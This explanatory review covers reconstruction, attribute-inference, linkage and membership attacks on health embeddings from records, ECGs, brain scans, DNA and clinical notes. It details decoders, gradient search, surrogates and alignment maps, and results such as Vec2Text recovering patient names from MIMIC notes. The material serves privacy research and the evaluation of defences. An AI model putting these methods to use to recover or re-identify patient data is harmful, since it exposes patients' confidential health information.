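# Reconstruction attacks on health embeddings and whether projection defences resist them

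## What is a health embedding, and what would it mean to reconstruct the patient data behind it?

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model computes from an input and that later tasks use in place of that input. The model, or the part of it that computes the embedding, is called the encoder. In medicine, the input may be a patient's laboratory values and diagnoses, a doctor's note, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a scan or a stretch of DNA. Hospitals, companies and research groups store and share these vectors, often assuming that nobody can recover the patient's data from them. A reconstruction attack, also called inversion, is an attempt to recover all or part of the input from its embedding. One proposed defence is projection, which turns the data or the embedding into another vector, usually a shorter one, before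 anyone else receives it.

### From a record to a vector

*EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes a typical encoder for electronic health records. Its look-up tables hold a vector for every medical code, age and position in the sequence of visits. The encoder combines the vectors for each entry in the record and passes them through a Transformer, a neural network that adjusts each entry's vector based on the others. It then averages the entry vectors within each visit, and averages the visit vectors into one vector for the patient.

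An invented patient shows the arithmetic. She is 58, her blood creatinine is high (a sign of failing kidneys), and her record carries codes for type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. Suppose that vectors have only three numbers and that the look-up tables contain these:

| Entry | Vector |
|---|---|
| Female | (0.3, −0.1, 0.0) |
| Creatinine, high | (0.1, 0.8, −0.4) |
| Type 2 diabetes | (−0.6, 0.5, 0.2) |
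| Chronic kidney disease | (0.2, 0.8, −0.6) |
| Age 58 | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) |

If we leave out the Transformer, we can add the age vector to each of the other four and take the average, which gives the patient the embedding (0.4, 0.6, −0.1). Every entry in the record contributes to all three numbers, so no single number represents the creatinine or the diabetes. With vectors this short, many different records would have roughly the same embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so far fewer plausible records fit any one of them.

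General-purpose language models can also turn a patient's record into a vector if the record is written as plain text. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, wrote each record as a list of lines. Their example includes a blood pressure of 148 over 80, a pulse of 121, a body mass index of 18.7, several drugs, a long-term urinary catheter and the word "FEMALE". The language model Qwen3-Embedding-8B turned each list into 4,096 numbers, while a specialist health-record model, CLMBR-T-Base, produced 768. A simple classifier then used the vector to make predictions, such as whether the patient would stay in hospital for more than a week. The two encoders did equally well on average over 15 such tasks. When the researchers deleted the laboratory results from the text, predictions of later laboratory results became much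 worse, so the vector must normally contain much of the information in those results.

Encoders also capture attributes they were not trained to represent. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) describes an encoder trained only on hospital diagnosis histories. The main direction of variation in its embeddings followed age closely, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.746 (1 would be a perfect ordering). Mean age rose from 32.8 years in the lowest tenth of patients along that direction to 89.5 in the highest. The correlation with sex was only 0.071, but this is weak evidence that the embeddings hide sex, because the direction accounts for 12.1% of their variance and sex may well be recoverable from the rest.

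### Why people share embeddings, and why they think it safe

Medical centres share embeddings largely to save money. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that centres working together can save on storage, data transfer and the computing needed to train later models by exchanging embeddings instead of images. The paper describes a custodian that holds the raw images, runs them through a public encoder and releases the vectors, on which recipients train small models. Researchers have already published embeddings of chest X-rays in this way.

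Commercial services create a second route. *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly run ECG encoders in the cloud, where a client sends in a heart trace and gets back a compact embedding for diagnosis or other tasks. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) describes "feature APIs", interfaces that export embeddings for search, grouping of patients or personalisation while the model itself stays private. Search databases also hold embeddings. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model finds relevant documents before it answers by comparing the question's embedding with stored document embeddings. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reviews attacks in which someone intercepts these embeddings and translates them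 back into the documents or queries.

Privacy is sometimes the reason for sharing embeddings. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) consider two institutions that want to work together on genetic data, where one sends embeddings to avoid sharing the DNA sequences. They acknowledge that the existing work they build on consists of research pipelines, and that they know of no documented service that releases patients' DNA embeddings. It is hard to tell from this literature how many real patients' embeddings of any kind are in circulation.

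People believe embeddings are safe mostly because of how they look. *ctELM* (2026), a study of clinical trial embeddings, mentions a common view that their "black box" nature makes them inherently secure. An embedding contains no name, date of birth or other field that a person could read. It is also much smaller than its input. The encoders tested in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) reduce a brain scan to between 384 and 2,048 numbers. Many encoders also finish by averaging, which seems to discard the order of the input.

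The embedding may still contain this information. Averaging the vectors for a DNA sequence removes the explicit positions, as Kreuer and colleagues point out, but each vector may already encode where its piece sat and what surrounded it. They add that researchers judge embeddings by how well they serve later tasks, which favours encoders that keep as much of the input as possible. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), an attack on a commercial embedding model recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, though these were prompts of 60 to 80 characters, much shorter than a hospital discharge summary.

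### Four things an attacker may want

In reconstruction the attacker wants the input itself. Somebody who obtains the embedding that a cloud service returned for a patient's ECG might try to redraw the trace. The result need not be perfect to do harm. A redrawn trace could miss the exact height of each wave and still show the timing by which a cardiologist recognises a disease, which is why Lee and colleagues measured the error in the waveform and also ran disease classifiers on the rebuilt signals. (The word has an older use in privacy research, where it means recovering a table of individual records from published statistics. Here it always means recovering an input from its embedding.)

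Attribute inference has a narrower aim, which is to learn a single property of the input or the patient. He and colleagues consider a custodian who releases chest X-ray embeddings so that others can learn to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The attacker wants to know which patients had a chest tube, since a tube reveals past invasive treatment. A hospital in the project could look up which of its own patients had one, train a classifier on their embeddings, and apply it to the other patients' embeddings without reconstructing any X-rays.

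A linkage attack matches an embedding, or a reconstruction, to a named or known person in another dataset. *Anonymization*, a 2024 review by Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues, describes a classic case from 1997, in which Latanya Sweeney found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset by comparing dates of birth, sexes and postal codes with the voter register. With embeddings, the attacker compares vectors instead. Bajar and colleagues imagine a patient who has had brain scans at two clinics. An attacker with the scans from one clinic runs them through the public encoder that the other clinic used, then looks for the closest vectors among those it released. If the attacker's scans carry names, the match identifies the patient. In one of the two datasets that Bajar and colleagues tested, the closest vector belonged to the right person up to 99% of the time.

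Membership inference means working out whether a person's data was used to train the encoder. Wang and colleagues argue that the answer can be sensitive even if no heart trace leaks, because it may reveal that the person attended a certain hospital, enrolled in a study or belongs to a group with a stigmatised condition.

An attack can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A rebuilt record may have no name attached, so Gadotti and colleagues treat reconstruction as a possible step towards re-identification rather than as re-identification itself. Bajar and colleagues linked patients and predicted their recorded sex without reconstructing any scans. A defence could therefore stop reconstruction completely and still leave patients exposed to these other attacks.

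### Recovering an input is different from extracting training data

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has an embedding and tries to recover the input that produced it. The patient's data need not have been used to train the encoder. Bajar and colleagues tested five encoders on two scan collections that had not been used to train any of them, and the embeddings still leaked information about patients.

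Training data extraction is a different problem, in which the attacker has the model and wants the records it was trained on. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested for it by giving a health-record model parts of its training patients' histories. Given only details such as age and sex, the model was close to chance at predicting a sensitive infectious disease. Given the first 50 codes of the record, it did clearly better. But they caution against counting every correct prediction as a leak. A model that predicts tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss is applying general medical patterns. It has memorised a patient's record if it predicts tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

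*Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* addresses both problems. Its attack uses only the parameters of a fine-tuned model to reconstruct the embeddings of the training images, then tries to turn those embeddings into pictures. It produced no recognisable image across seven medical datasets and sixteen models, and the study rates the current risk as low. This is reassuring for hospitals that publish a model, but the rating should not be applied to hospitals that publish embeddings, because their attacker already has the exact vectors and can skip the first step.

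### Projection, and what "resistant" can mean

A projection of a vector forms new numbers as weighted sums of the old ones, usually fewer of them. When there are fewer, different vectors can have the same projection, just as objects of different shapes can cast the same shadow. Shortening vectors while keeping what matters for some purpose is called dimensionality reduction. The weights can come from the data, as in principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They can also be chosen at random, as in a random projection, whose owner may keep them secret, or learned by a small neural network. A hospital could project the raw data before encoding it, or project the embedding afterwards.

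Most of these methods were not designed to hide data. *Comprehensive review of dimensionality reduction algorithms* (Wani, 2025) lists reversibility and re-identification among their risks. One standard method, the autoencoder, learns to shorten vectors by having a second network rebuild the original from the short version. An attacker who knows what patient records tend to look like may also be able to estimate the missing dimensions.

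The term "reconstruction-resistant" is meaningful only if the attacker is specified. Gadotti and colleagues use the term adversary model for a description of what the attacker wants and can do, especially which other data the attacker has. In Bajar and colleagues' adversary model, for example, the attacker has the released embeddings, knows the encoder and the preprocessing, and has other brain scans, but does not have the hospital's scans or the names and labels that go with them. An attacker who also had a few of the hospital's scans and their released embeddings would be stronger, and might defeat a defence that had resisted the weaker attacker.

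European data protection law is moving in a similar direction. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, released its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one party and personal for another. If a hospital sends extracts of patient records to an independent research institute, the test for the institute is whether it could identify the patients by means it is reasonably likely to use. The hospital may still be able to identify them, in which case the data remain personal for the hospital. The guidelines also recommend periodic reassessment, because identification tends to get easier as techniques improve and more outside data become available. A finding that embeddings resist reconstruction can therefore become outdated.

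A claim of resistance must also specify the protected information. In the chest X-ray example, the custodian wants recipients to be able to detect a collapsed lung but not the chest tube. The two occur together so often that anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a fair guess about the tube without the embedding. He et al. therefore separate what the diagnosis already reveals from what the embedding adds. Similarly, the EDPB does not count a conclusion that follows from general knowledge about the population as a leak from the data. A usable claim of resistance is therefore that a specified attacker cannot recover specified information from the released vectors beyond a specified level.

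Three measures of that level come up repeatedly:

- Relative error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true value, so a creatinine of 2.0 rebuilt as 1.8 has a relative error of 0.1.
- R² is the share of the variance between patients that the reconstruction recovers: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every patient the average.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the attacker's score ranks a random patient with the attribute above a random patient without it, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

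Relative error and R² can give very different impressions of the same attack. Blood sodium is close to 140 millimoles per litre in nearly everyone, so an attacker who guesses 140 for every patient will have a relative error of a few per cent, which looks like a serious breach, but an R² of about zero.

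## How does an attacker turn an embedding back into its input?

Let x be the input, Φ the encoder and e = Φ(x) the embedding. The attacker has e and wants x. Encoders rarely have a known inverse, and different inputs may share an embedding, so attackers estimate x instead of solving for it. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as finding a function f such that f(Φ(x)) ≈ x. Published methods differ in whether and how they find f, and in how much access to the encoder they need.

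### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access has the encoder's architecture and weights, which anyone can download if the encoder is public. Query access, also called black-box access, lets the attacker submit inputs and see their embeddings, but not the weights. An attacker with neither may still have some inputs paired with their embeddings, perhaps because a few patients' records leaked along with their vectors. The weakest attackers have only the released vectors and auxiliary data.

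| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Linear decoder | Pairs of inputs and vectors, from queries or a leak |
| Search | The weights, to follow gradients; queries are enough for testing candidates one by one |
| Neural decoder | Many pairs, usually made by querying the encoder with auxiliary data |
| Surrogate encoder | Auxiliary data and some knowledge of the encoder or its outputs |
| Alignment map | A second encoder that the attacker controls, and a few leaked vectors or pairs |

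An attacker who can query the encoder can make pairs of notes and embeddings by running public notes through it, and a million notes give a million pairs. This does not work if the hospital applies a secret transformation to the embeddings before releasing them, because the public encoder's output no longer matches the released vectors. The attacker then needs genuine known pairs. For this reason, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving EHR Transformation with Mathematical Guarantees*, tested their transformations of intensive-care records against attackers with no known pairs, a few and many.

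### A linear decoder

The simplest decoder multiplies the embedding by a matrix W. The attacker collects n pairs (xᵢ, eᵢ), subtracts the average input and the average embedding, and chooses the W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − W eᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the total squared error on the pairs. The second penalises large weights, which keeps W from fitting accidents of a small sample, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution:

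W = XᵀE (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹

Each row of X is an input, the same row of E is its embedding, and I is the identity matrix. To reconstruct the input behind a new embedding, the attacker subtracts the average embedding, multiplies by W and adds the average input.

Suppose an embedding is a single number and the attacker wants the patient's creatinine. Three known patients have embeddings of −1, 0 and 1 and creatinine values of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.8, which average 1.2. With λ = 0.5, the formula gives W = 1.0 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.4, so a new patient whose embedding is 2 gets an estimate of 1.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0. Without the penalty, the estimate would be 2.2. The penalty pulls every estimate towards the known patients' average, which is a sensible default when the attacker has few pairs.

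An attacker can train a linear decoder using only pairs of embeddings and inputs, without knowing anything else about the encoder. The decoder cannot fit a strongly nonlinear relationship between embedding and input, but it can still recover a good deal of information. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026) applied ridge decoders to embeddings of brain recordings (EEG) from three encoders. The decoders recovered information about how the signal's power was spread across frequencies, even for people who were not in the decoder's training data. This was attribute inference, because Tai did not reconstruct the recordings.

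### Searching for an input that fits

An attacker can also run the encoder on candidate records one at a time and look for an embedding close to the target's. The invented patient in the previous section had the embedding (0.4, 0.6, −0.1). An attacker with the look-up tables might first guess a woman of 58 with high creatinine and kidney disease. That record gives roughly (0.6, 0.6, −0.2), about 0.2 away from the target. Adding type 2 diabetes to the guess brings the distance to zero.

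Trying every candidate is hopeless for longer inputs. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten words. Most searches therefore use gradients, which tell the attacker how to change each part of the candidate to bring its embedding closer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, looked for the x that minimises

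‖Φ(x) − e‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the candidate's embedding and the target's. The prior term, R(x), is large for inputs that do not look real. Researchers inverting an image-recognition network began with random noise and followed the gradient back through every layer. Their prior terms penalised extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For a laboratory panel, R could penalise a blood sodium of 300 mmol/L, which is too high for a living patient.

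An attacker cannot apply gradients directly to text, because words cannot be changed by small amounts. Song and Raghunathan instead let each position in the text hold a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, adjusted the weights by gradient, and kept the word with the largest weight. For deep encoders, they first fitted a linear map from the final embedding back to an earlier layer, then searched for words that matched that layer's output. When that layer is an average of word vectors, the attacker only has to find a few words whose vectors produce the known average. The invented patient's embedding is an average of this kind, with medical codes in place of words. Song and Raghunathan's white-box and query-only attacks on popular sentence encoders recovered between 50% and 70% of the input words, but not their order.

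An attacker needs the model's weights to follow gradients, but can run a search with only queries. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the attacker compares the vector for a single word or word fragment with a public table of such vectors and picks the nearest. For whole sentences, methods such as Vec2Text and ZSInvert embed a guess, compare it with the target and revise it. The search can often stop before it recovers the exact text. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) observes that someone who steals a database of embeddings wants the documents' confidential content and does not need their exact wording.

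### Training a neural decoder

A search starts from scratch for every target, whereas an attacker can train a decoder once and use it on any number of embeddings. The attacker runs auxiliary inputs x₁, …, xₙ through the encoder and trains a neural network f to minimise the reconstruction loss

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − f(Φ(xᵢ))‖²

For text, the decoder writes one word at a time. Its loss is −Σᵢ log Pr(wᵢ | Φ(x), w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), which is small when the decoder gives each correct word a high probability, given the embedding and the words before it. Training a decoder can take days, but running it is quick. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015), an image decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

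Dosovitskiy and Brox also explain that a decoder trained on squared error learns to produce the average of all the inputs that could have given the embedding, weighted by how common they are. Suppose that half the patients with a certain embedding have a creatinine of 1.0 and the other half 3.0. The best such decoder outputs 2.0, which none of them has. In images, this averaging appears as blur. Search tends to err in the opposite way. Its reconstructions from the deeper layers of the same network were sharper than the decoder's, but had the wrong colours and misplaced objects.

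The auxiliary data must resemble the target's but need not include the target. In *An Analysis of the Vulnerability of Two Common Deep Learning-Based Medical Image…*, Subbanna, Wilms and colleagues (2021) trained decoders on 30 people's brain scans and used them to reconstruct ten other people's scans from a network's internal representations, repeating this until all 40 scans had been targets. With the more vulnerable of two networks, 30 of the 40 reconstructions resembled the correct person's scan more than anyone else's. Thirty scans is a very small training set, but all 40 came from one collection and were already aligned with each other, which must have helped. Text decoders usually train on far more data. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* used a corpus of about 8.8 million passages from the web.

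Kreuer and colleagues note that a decoder works only for a particular encoder, layer and method of averaging, so the attacker also has to know which of these produced the vector. They expect an attacker to be able to work this out from the vector's length, its metadata or a few queries.

### Why a "black box" is no barrier

*Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) compared attackers with different access on the same task. The researchers split an image classifier in two, as when a phone runs the early layers and a cloud server runs the rest, and tried to recover the image from the vector that passes between the two parts. The table gives the structural similarity between the originals and the reconstructions for small colour photographs. A score of 1 means the images are identical, and the researchers treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

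| Where the network was split | Search using the weights | Decoder trained on similar photographs | Decoder trained on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1st convolutional layer | 0.996 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| After 4th | 0.694 | 0.680 | 0.293 |
| After 6th | 0.163 | 0.220 | 0.044 |

With similar photographs to train on, the attacker who could only query the network did about as well as the one who had its weights. These networks were small by today's standards, but the reason applies to larger ones too. A decoder learns from examples which inputs go with which vectors, so the attacker doesn't need to know the equations inside the encoder. Non-linearity makes the inverse hard to write down, but neural networks can learn non-linear functions from examples. Dosovitskiy and Brox even inverted local binary patterns, a type of image feature that gradients can't pass through.

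An embedding would really protect its input only if it lost information, for example if several patients' records had the same embedding. Kreuer and colleagues looked for such collisions in DNA by comparing the embeddings of 2,000 sequences, each 100 letters long. They found no two that were identical, though a sample of this size cannot rule out collisions elsewhere.

Keeping the encoding secret does not protect the data for long if the attacker can obtain inputs paired with their encodings. In *Decoy*, Segalini, Soi and colleagues (2026) study a data owner who scrambles confidential time series before sending them to an outside company for model training. They leaked some of the series together with their encodings and trained ridge and neural decoders on the pairs. They measured reconstruction error on a scale where always guessing the middle of the possible range scores 1. On the FingerMovements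 dataset, after two series leaked, the error was 0.12 for an older encoding that used a private neural network and about 0.85 for their own method. After 128 series, it was about 0.02 for both the older encoding and one version of theirs. Each series supplies many overlapping windows, so the decoders had far more than 128 pairs to learn from. Still, any encoding that applies the same function to every record is open to this attack, because the decoder can learn the inverse without the key.

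### When the attacker cannot query the encoder

An attacker who cannot query the encoder can build a surrogate that imitates it and attack that instead. He, Zhang and Lee tested this with an attacker who held only the later layers of the network and some labelled images. The attacker trained substitute early layers until the whole network classified the images correctly, then ran the search on the substitute. With the right architecture, similarity exceeded 0.9 when the network was split after the first layer, but it never exceeded 0.28 when the split came after the fourth, so the loss of queries did matter. Huang and colleagues had more success with text encoders, and their surrogate attack clearly outperformed earlier methods in tests that included a clinical dataset.

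Surrogates are harder to build when the defence involves secret randomness. *DeepInvert* (2026) considers language models whose owners scramble the embeddings at random. The attacker knows the scrambling method but not the random values, so they build a "shadow" copy with their own random values. A decoder trained on one shadow copy transferred poorly to the real embeddings because it overfitted to that copy. Training on several copies with different random values improved the attack substantially, because the decoder then had to rely on features that don't depend on those values.

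Alignment maps instead translate the target's vectors into a space for which the attacker already has a decoder. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two attacks that do this, ALGEN and Zero2Text. ALGEN learns a linear map from the target encoder's space to the attacker's, while Zero2Text keeps updating a ridge regression between the two spaces as it queries the encoder. Secretly rotating the embeddings stops an attacker from comparing them directly with a public table, but *Privacy from Symmetry* acknowledges that it does not rule out attacks that learn such an alignment.

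Tai tested alignment on the EEG encoders. He passed the same recordings through two encoders, fitted a ridge map from one set of embeddings to the other, and then applied a decoder trained only for the second encoder. This worked in all six directions between the three encoders. The correlation between the decoded and true frequency content exceeded that of the control vectors by at least 0.081, taking the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Tai also proved that, under a simplified linear model, the gain over the controls is at least

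√(β / (1 + τ²)) − ε − ρ₀

where β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two encoders represent the same attributes, τ² is the noise in the target embeddings, ε is the loss from an imperfect map, and ρ₀ is the highest correlation that the controls reach. Tai's estimates of β range from 0.008 to 0.198, so the first term is at most 0.44. Alignment therefore transfers only what both encoders represent, which in this case was enough for a real but limited leak.

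*Embedding Inference Attack* finds that every reconstruction attack it surveys needs either access to the encoder or a set of leaked pairs of inputs and embeddings. An attacker needs less to recover cruder information. Segalini and colleagues estimated the average level of each time series using only the encoded vectors and the range of possible values.

### What the prior supplies

The attacker's prior is what they know about plausible inputs before seeing the embedding. Bayes' theorem shows how it combines with the embedding:

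p(x | e) ∝ p(e | x) · p(x)

The probability of an input given the embedding is proportional to how likely that input is to produce the embedding, multiplied by how common such inputs are (the prior). In a search, the distance term represents the first factor and λR(x) represents the second. A trained decoder learns its prior from the auxiliary data.

The prior matters more when the embedding retains less of the input. He, Zhang and Lee found that a decoder trained on random noise could rebuild photographs almost perfectly from the first layer's output, which still held nearly all the information in them. It failed on the fourth layer's output, but a decoder trained on real photographs still produced recognisable images. For attacks that search for the input, they recommend a larger λ when the vector comes from a deeper layer.

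A strong prior can supply details that the vector does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed features from greyscale versions of photographs and trained decoders to produce colour images from them. The decoders often coloured sky, sea and grass correctly because they had learned their usual colours, but they left some people grey and occasionally chose a wrong colour. A decoder for health records could add metformin, a common diabetes drug, to the record of a diabetic patient who has never taken it. The record would look convincing, so the attacker could not easily tell the recovered details from the invented ones.

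Filling gaps in this way is a standard statistical task called imputation. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic tables of personal data, concludes that "every better imputer is a better attack". An accurate reconstruction is therefore not always evidence of a leak from the embedding. On a dataset called Heartbeat, Segalini and colleagues found that the average of two leaked series was over a thousand times more accurate than guessing the middle of the range. Decoders attacking the researchers' own encoding did hardly any better than that average, however many series leaked. Against the older encoding, decoders cut the error by a further factor of six to eight, and only this further reduction is due to the encoded vectors.

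This problem is worse for DNA, because people's genomes are nearly identical and the human reference genome is public. When Kreuer and colleagues tested their decoder on sequences from real individuals, most of the sequences matched the reference exactly. They therefore caution that high average similarity is only limited evidence that an attacker can recover the variants that distinguish one person from another.

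## What has been recovered from embeddings of clinical text?

In 2020, an attacker could tell from the embedding of a short medical description whether the description contained a particular word, such as "chest". By 2023, attackers could recover most of the wording of a short clinical note, usually including the patient's name. Later work has mostly reduced the data and access an attacker needs.

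### Looking for single words

In *Privacy Risks of General-Purpose Language Models*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) imagined a hospital that wants software to direct patients to the right department. An outside company offers to build it and asks only for embeddings of the patients' descriptions of their illness. The researchers first tried to turn such embeddings back into text with a standard decoder, but recovered almost nothing useful. They then tried the easier task of inferring whether a description mentions a given body part. This is attribute inference, but an attacker who repeats it for many words can piece together the gist of a text.

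The test data were 120,000 descriptions from Medicare's public records of provider charges, averaging ten words each, such as "CT scan of blood vessel of head with contrast". Pan and colleagues embedded the descriptions with eight language models, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, and looked for ten words such as "head", "foot" and "ankle".

They designed one attack for someone who has a shadow corpus, meaning other texts of the same kind as the targets, such as anonymised descriptions published by a hospital. Few of these texts contain any given word, so a classifier trained on them could score well by always answering no. To prevent this, they made a second version of each text, putting the word in place of another if the text lacked it and replacing it with another if the text had it. They then embedded all the texts and trained a small classifier to separate those with the word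 from those without.

This classifier was more than 99% accurate on BERT embeddings and more than 95% accurate on those from the other models, except RoBERTa and Transformer-XL, where accuracy was around 80%. The attacker also needed little data. Against three versions of GPT-2, accuracy was above 90% with a shadow corpus of more than 100 texts, and fell to between 59% and 69% with ten.

The other attack assumes the attacker has no medical text. Pan and colleagues took 2,000 restaurant reviews containing the word "salad" and swapped words to make examples with and without each body part. A classifier trained on these examples was almost perfect on restaurant reviews, but when the researchers applied one to medical descriptions, it did no better than chance. Its boundary between the two groups was almost at right angles to the one needed for medical text.

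They got around this with a domain-adversarial network. A small layer reduces each embedding to 25 numbers, and one classifier uses these to predict whether the word is present. A second classifier predicts from the same numbers whether the text is a restaurant review or a medical description, and training adjusts the layer to make this classifier fail. The layer therefore learns to keep signs of the word that are common to both kinds of text. Training requires the stolen medical embeddings but not the medical texts. Accuracy on BERT embeddings averaged about 75%.

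In both tests, half the descriptions contained the word, so guessing would have scored 50%. Most words are much rarer in a real collection. Suppose 50 descriptions in 1,000 mention the head, and the classifier is right 75% of the time whether or not a description does. It will flag about 38 of the 50 and about 238 of the other 950, so only 14% of its flags will be right. With 99% accuracy, 84% would be right. The attack with a shadow corpus could therefore expose individual patients, while the one based on restaurant reviews would usually reveal little about any one patient.

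Pan and colleagues could recover exact details when they knew the format of the text. They generated 1,000 Chinese identity numbers, which include the holder's date of birth, and trained separate classifiers for the year, month and day. They recovered the whole date from Transformer-XL embeddings 49% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for guessing.

### Vec2Text: guess, embed and correct

A decoder that writes out a text in one go rarely gets every word right. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, developed a method called Vec2Text that corrects its own guesses. The aim is to find the text x whose embedding Φ(x) has the highest cosine similarity to the target embedding e. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The attack has four steps:

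1. A decoder writes a first guess, x₀, using only e.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the encoder and gets back its embedding, Φ(x₀).
3. A second network, the corrector, receives e, Φ(x₀), the difference e − Φ(x₀) and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess, x₁.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new guess, up to 50 times.

The attacker can also keep several candidates in each round and continue with those whose embeddings are closest to the target. In one of the researchers' examples, the target was a Wikipedia sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the wrong birth date and town, the third lacked a comma, and the fourth was exact.

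Morris and colleagues trained Vec2Text on five million Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly two dozen words. It reconstructs text from the embeddings of GTR-base, a public model that turns each passage into 768 numbers. On new passages, its first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, it recovered 41% of the texts exactly, and keeping several candidates in each round raised this to 92%.

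Most of this success depended on querying the encoder. In a separate comparison, a version trained to correct its guesses without using the guesses' embeddings recovered 4.2% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the version that used them. Vec2Text recovered almost as many texts when it started from random tokens as when it started from the decoder's guess.

The clinical test used notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records. The database has no real names, so Morris and colleagues used a version into which other researchers had inserted fake ones. They shortened each note to 32 tokens and used only notes that contained a name.

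| Share recovered from MIMIC-III notes | First guess | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| Last names | 27.8% | 95.3% |
| Full names | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| Whole text, exactly | 0% | 26.0% |

The names are the most worrying part of this result. A decoder can often guess a drug from a diagnosis, as the previous section explained, but the fake names had no connection with the patients' illnesses, so the attack must have recovered them from the embeddings. It did this with a decoder trained on Wikipedia and no medical text.

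Vec2Text recovered the medical content less reliably. It was best at general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at specific terms such as "hypoxic" (short of oxygen). It also garbled some names. In one note, it changed the surname Arntson to Arpson but still described an infant with a breathing tube. An attacker with a list of the hospital's patients could probably correct a mistake like that.

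The attack required modest resources. Training the slowest model took about two days on four graphics processors. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding five million 70-token documents with OpenAI's service cost $35 at 2023 prices.

### Attacks that need less access

Vec2Text needs millions of pairs of texts and embeddings for training, and then a query to the encoder for every correction. Three later methods each remove part of this requirement, so running a private encoder may not protect a hospital.

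The attack in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* requires no queries to the embedding model. The attacker trains a surrogate model on leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, then trains a decoder on the surrogate's output. Huang and colleagues tested this on the first sentences of MIMIC-III notes, with 4,000 leaked pairs. The attack recovered the patient's age and sex about 99% of the time and the disease 79% of the time.

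These figures may be too high. The paper does not seem to explain how the researchers kept the test notes separate from the leaked ones. Some of its sample reconstructions differ from the originals only by synonyms, and the researchers had used synonyms to create extra training examples. If the training data included some of the test notes, or very similar ones, the attack would have been partly reproducing memorised text. A leak of 4,000 notes with their embeddings would be a serious breach in itself.

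Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the number of leaked pairs. Their attacker first trains a decoder for an encoder of their own, using 150,000 public sentences. Leaked pairs are needed only to translate from the target encoder's vectors to the attacker's. The attacker runs the leaked texts through their own encoder and looks for the matrix W that minimises

Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

Here vᵢ is the leaked embedding of text i, and aᵢ is the attacker's own embedding of the same text, both written as rows. This is the linear decoder from the previous section, but it has no penalty on large weights and predicts the attacker's embedding instead of the input. To attack a new embedding e, the attacker computes eW and passes it to the decoder for their own embeddings.

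Chen and colleagues scored the reconstructions from 0 to 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 on two OpenAI encoders. Its decoder scored only 54 on the attacker's own embeddings, which needed no translation, so a better decoder would probably improve the attack. Vec2Text, trained on up to 1,000 pairs, scored less than 20 on every encoder they tried.

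*ALGEN* also describes a single leaked pair as enough for a partially successful attack, with a score of about 10. Random vectors scored 7, so this is a small gain, and the mathematics suggests that it has little to do with the target. With one pair (v, a), the standard least-squares solution is W = vᵀa / ‖v‖². The translated vector is then

eW = (e · v / ‖v‖²) a

With one leaked pair, the fraction is a single number, so the decoder receives a multiple of the same vector a, the embedding of the leaked text, whichever document the attacker is trying to read. With 30 pairs, the translated vectors can vary in up to 30 directions, and the score passes 20. For a hospital, a leak of a few hundred notes with their embeddings is much more worrying than a leak of one.

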